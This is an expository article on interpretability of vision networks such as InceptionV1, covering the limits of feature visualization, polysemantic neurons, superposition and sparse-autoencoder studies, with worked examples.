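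In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) optimized images for InceptionV1's output classes and measured how closely each layer's response to them resembled its response to photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

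This test used class neurons at the end of the network, so it does not directly measure images made for mixed4a. Some of the difference is also expected, because photographs of one class often share a background, which optimization is supposed to leave out. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features may differ, but they argue that a good image of a cat should still excite the middle layers' detectors for parts of a cat. Backgrounds alone are unlikely to explain a score near 0 in those layers.

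They also built a version of InceptionV1 designed to produce misleading optimized images. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images under optimization with 99.49% accuracy, and the network then processes the two differently. Optimizing an image for a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs can produce a donut. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. No one suspects the ordinary InceptionV1 of containing such a circuit, but the example shows that a neuron's optimized image can be unrelated to what the neuron responds to in photographs.

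Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and which inputs produce them, does not guarantee that we can predict its value anywhere else, or even whether that value is closer to the top or the bottom. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a typical neuron's image is misleading.

The best defense of the method is that it finds possibilities for other methods to check. An optimized image shows that a particular input excites a neuron, even if no photograph contains that input. It can also suggest a hypothesis about photographs, as the images of fur did for mixed4a:143. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call the method useful and recommend it for exploration, but not for confirmation. Researchers still use it this way. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw one optimized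 image for each feature, next to nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active.

Newer versions are meant to make the images look more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the optimizer with feature statistics from real images, which reduces artifacts and repeated patterns. As with image generators, the added realism makes it harder to tell which details come from the network.

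The strength of the activations is another problem for blends. Geirhos and colleagues note that optimized images usually excite neurons much more strongly than photographs do. Two neurons that fire strongly together in a blend may rarely or never do so in a photograph, so the blend may show a part of activation space that the network rarely reaches, if at all, in normal use.

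## How a layer can hold more features than neurons

The 2017 additions are easiest to interpret when each neuron has one clear meaning, but many neurons don't. Neuron mixed4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such mixtures as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

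Olah and colleagues returned to the neuron in 2020 and argued that it doesn't detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its optimized images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than something all three have in common.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between features. The claim that features are directions offers a way around this, because "car front" could have its own direction that combines many neurons, including neuron 55.

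One circuit in InceptionV1 suggests how such mixtures arise. Layer mixed4c has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car neuron instead feeds several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. So the network separates cars from dogs and then mixes them again. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons, and that a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they don't appear together. They called this superposition.

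Researchers now use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. The car circuit shows neurons sharing a feature, but not how many features the layer represents.

### Three features in two neurons

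Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. The best it can do is to spread their directions evenly, at 120° to each other:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The layer's response is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the response with the feature's direction and apply a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, which leads to these readings:

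| Active features | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back exactly. When two are active, each loses half its value to the other.

When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of reading can then recover them, because the response is the same as for an image with none of the features. When only two are active, a more elaborate decoder could work out both values, because each point in the plane can be written as a positive combination of at most two of the directions in only one way. A single later neuron can't do this, because it only computes a weighted sum and a ReLU.

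Two features don't interfere when each has its own neuron. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so when both are active the response is (1, 1), and reading it along either direction still gives 1. The 2017 additions are like this if each neuron represents only one feature. The joint images did involve a trade-off in how strongly one picture can excite both neurons, but this doesn't affect how to read the response.

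### Why superposition needs rare features

Whether the triangle is worth the errors it causes depends on how often its features occur together. If each of the three features is active in half of all images, independently of the others, then 57% of the images with at least one active feature have two or more. If each is active in only 1% of images, that share falls to 1%.

Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for an even smaller case, in which one neuron stores two on-off features as 1 and −1. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the average squared error for the two together is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an error of *p*. Sharing the neuron gives a smaller error whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

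The main result of *Toy Models of Superposition* is that training can find such arrangements by itself. The experiments used a small network that compresses a list *x* of made-up features into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it:

$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

The columns of *W* are the features' directions, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. In one experiment, 20 features of decreasing importance had to pass through five dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored features in overlapping directions. In a larger network, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, some features formed triangles like the one above, and others formed opposite pairs,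 tetrahedrons or pentagons.

The compressed numbers in this network can be negative, but InceptionV1's activations can't be negative after a ReLU. A second version of the network is closer to InceptionV1 because it also has a ReLU on the compressed layer. In that version, some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several, and neurons with several features became more common as the features became rarer. InceptionV1 also has both kinds, with curve detectors as an example of the first and mixed4e:55 as an example of the second.

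Larger layers can hold more features with less overlap. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two can't be smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

Among any three directions in a plane, the largest overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between two of them must be at least 0.5, which directions 120° apart achieve. For 8,192 directions in the 512 dimensions of mixed4a, this lower bound is only 0.04. But small overlaps add up. If 32 equally strong features in random directions are active at once, the other 31 typically shift the reading of each feature by about 0.25 of its strength (√31 × 1/√512), so even a large layer needs most features to be inactive most of the time.

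The toy networks also tended to overlap features that never occur together. Cats and cars fit this pattern. Cat faces and cat legs fit it less well because they often appear together, but the toy networks sometimes placed features that occur together close to each other when there was no room to keep them apart. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory, so mixed4e:55 is a weak test of it. The researchers wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

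### Composition and superposition

A layer can also represent more objects than it has neurons simply by combining features, which is easy to confuse with superposition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates the two with the example of colored shapes. Take four colors and four shapes, which make 16 colored shapes:

- With one neuron for each colored shape, the layer needs 16 neurons.
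- With composition, it has one neuron for each color and one for each shape, so it needs eight. A green square activates "green" and "square".
- With as much superposition as possible, it needs four. Each colored shape has its own pattern across them, just as four bits can encode 16 numbers.

The compositional layer has eight features and eight neurons, so it isn't in superposition. It can represent 16 objects because its features combine freely. The four-neuron layer has 16 features but can represent only one at a time. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states, and four features that can occur in any combination already use all of them. Olah therefore regards composition and superposition as competing strategies, although a layer can mix them if only a few features are active at once.

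The 2017 blends resemble composition. A black-and-white mosaic has two properties, and in the simplest account each has its own neuron. The blends are also consistent with superposition, which requires some meaningful directions to combine neurons, but they don't demonstrate it, because a layer can have such directions without having more features than neurons. If the network treated "black and white", "mosaic" and "black-and-white mosaic" as three separate features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), these two neurons would hold three features in superposition. But joint optimization could produce the same picture if the network had only the first two features.

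A network may sometimes need a separate feature for a combination. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. In a compositional code, its weights for "black" and "circle" must add up to more than some threshold, and so must those for "white" and "triangle". The weights for each of the other two combinations must add up to less. This is impossible, because the same four weights would have to total both more and less than twice the threshold. With one feature for each colored shape, a single neuron could make this distinction.

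### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Mixed neurons don't prove superposition either. Suppose two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether features' directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, not by how neurons behave. The rotation experiments make it unlikely that an entire AlexNet layer is rotated like this, but a few features could be.

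Chance can also produce mixed neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work on small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes pushed several features toward the same neuron, and certain kinds of noise or penalties during training then kept them there.

Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, may also make neurons more mixed, because networks may respond by spreading each feature over several neurons as a backup. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to 50%, so more mixing can go along with fewer features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

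### Searching InceptionV1 for hidden features

To test for superposition in a real network, one has to find directions that nobody knows in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$, called a dictionary, and rewrites each list of activations *x* as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where *b* is a constant list and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the activation of feature *i*. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active for any one input.

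In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five billion lists of activations from the network's first five layers, produced by ImageNet photographs. The dictionary sizes below are the paper's expansion factors multiplied by the number of neurons in InceptionV1.

| Layer | Neurons included | Expansion factor | Directions in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
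| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 filters | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 filters | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The known curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

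The autoencoders also split mixed neurons. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, separated into features for brightness gradients, color contrast and complex line patterns. Neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into one feature for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The double feature weakened and the single ones grew, which supports the suspicion. But it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

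These results are good evidence that early layers have meaningful directions that no single neuron matches, but weaker evidence for superposition. The dictionary sizes were chosen in advance, so they don't show how many features the network has, and Gorton gives examples of interpretable directions without counting them. Showing superposition among the 96 neurons from mixed3b would require finding more than 96 distinct features. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

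Bozoukov extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e, with 16 directions per neuron (8,192 in total for mixed4a) and 32 features active at a time. The features included animals facing left or right, colors, body parts and particular dog breeds. This study also relied on examples, and it did not examine mixed4e:55.

### Splitting neurons in other vision models

In the related network Inception V3, one neuron responds to both apples and sports scenes. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 photographs that activated this neuron most, grouped them by the whole layer's response, and averaged the responses in each group to get a direction. The neuron's own optimized image was hard to interpret, but the image for one direction showed round shapes with an apple's stem cavity, and the other showed large green areas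 like playing fields. The method is one way to select meaningful directions, a problem the 2017 article left open, although the directions it finds depend on the starting photographs.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rebuilt a network to separate features that shared a neuron. Neuron 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. The researchers measured how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to neuron 1660's activation for each class. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below the 0.5 cutoff they used to identify polysemantic neurons. They then replaced the neuron with two, one without the inputs specific to cauliflower and one without those specific to clocks. Both new neurons keep the inputs specific to neither class, which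 would therefore be counted twice. A third neuron subtracts these inputs once, so the three together reproduce the original activation.

Across all the neurons in that layer that met the cutoff, each new neuron responded to its own concept with 114% or 125% of the original activation on average, and to the other concept with −9% or −21%. The cutoff makes success more likely because it includes only neurons whose two concepts arrive through different inputs. The result still confirms that some mixed neurons resemble the car circuit, where one layer keeps concepts apart and the next merges them, though it doesn't show how many features the layer holds.

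Bereska and colleagues tried to measure that number. They trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. By this measure, a layer is in superposition when *F* is larger than its number of neurons. On toy networks, where reference values were available, the measure's correlation with them was 0.94.

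Training ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial examples increased the effective number of features in the deeper layers, and increased it more in wider networks. Such training should have reduced superposition if, as *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests, superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. These comparisons between networks don't settle whether a particular vision model has more features than neurons, because the absolute values depend on the size and penalty of the autoencoder used to measure them.

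### Features with more than one dimension

A direction gives each feature a single number, its activation, but some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, need more than one. When Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Together, the curve neurons cover the full circle of orientations.

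Suppose a layer represented a curve with strength *r* and angle *θ* as the point (*r* cos *θ*, *r* sin *θ*). Along the direction (1, 0), a value of 0.5 could mean a curve of strength 0.5 at 0° or a curve of strength 1 at 60°. Finding the strength and the angle requires both coordinates. Each curve neuron in InceptionV1 fires only near its own orientation, a narrower response than a cosine, so the circle of curve orientations probably takes up more than two dimensions.

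A sparse autoencoder would represent such a circle with several separate directions, and a larger dictionary could divide it more finely. Some of Gorton's additional curve detectors may therefore be extra points on one continuous feature. If so, they are weaker evidence that the layer has more features than neurons.

Bozoukov used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the directions associated with the 5×5 filters in mixed4b and mixed4c. The animal features appeared to form a ring around the others, but UMAP can distort shapes, so the ring may not exist in the original space. O'Mahony and colleagues found an Inception V3 neuron that responds to underwater scenes and scuba divers. Their method returned one direction or two for this neuron, depending on how different they required the groups to be. They suggested that such concepts may vary continuously.

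The number of features in a layer depends partly on how finely one divides them, so it is hard even to define a complete list of what a network represents.
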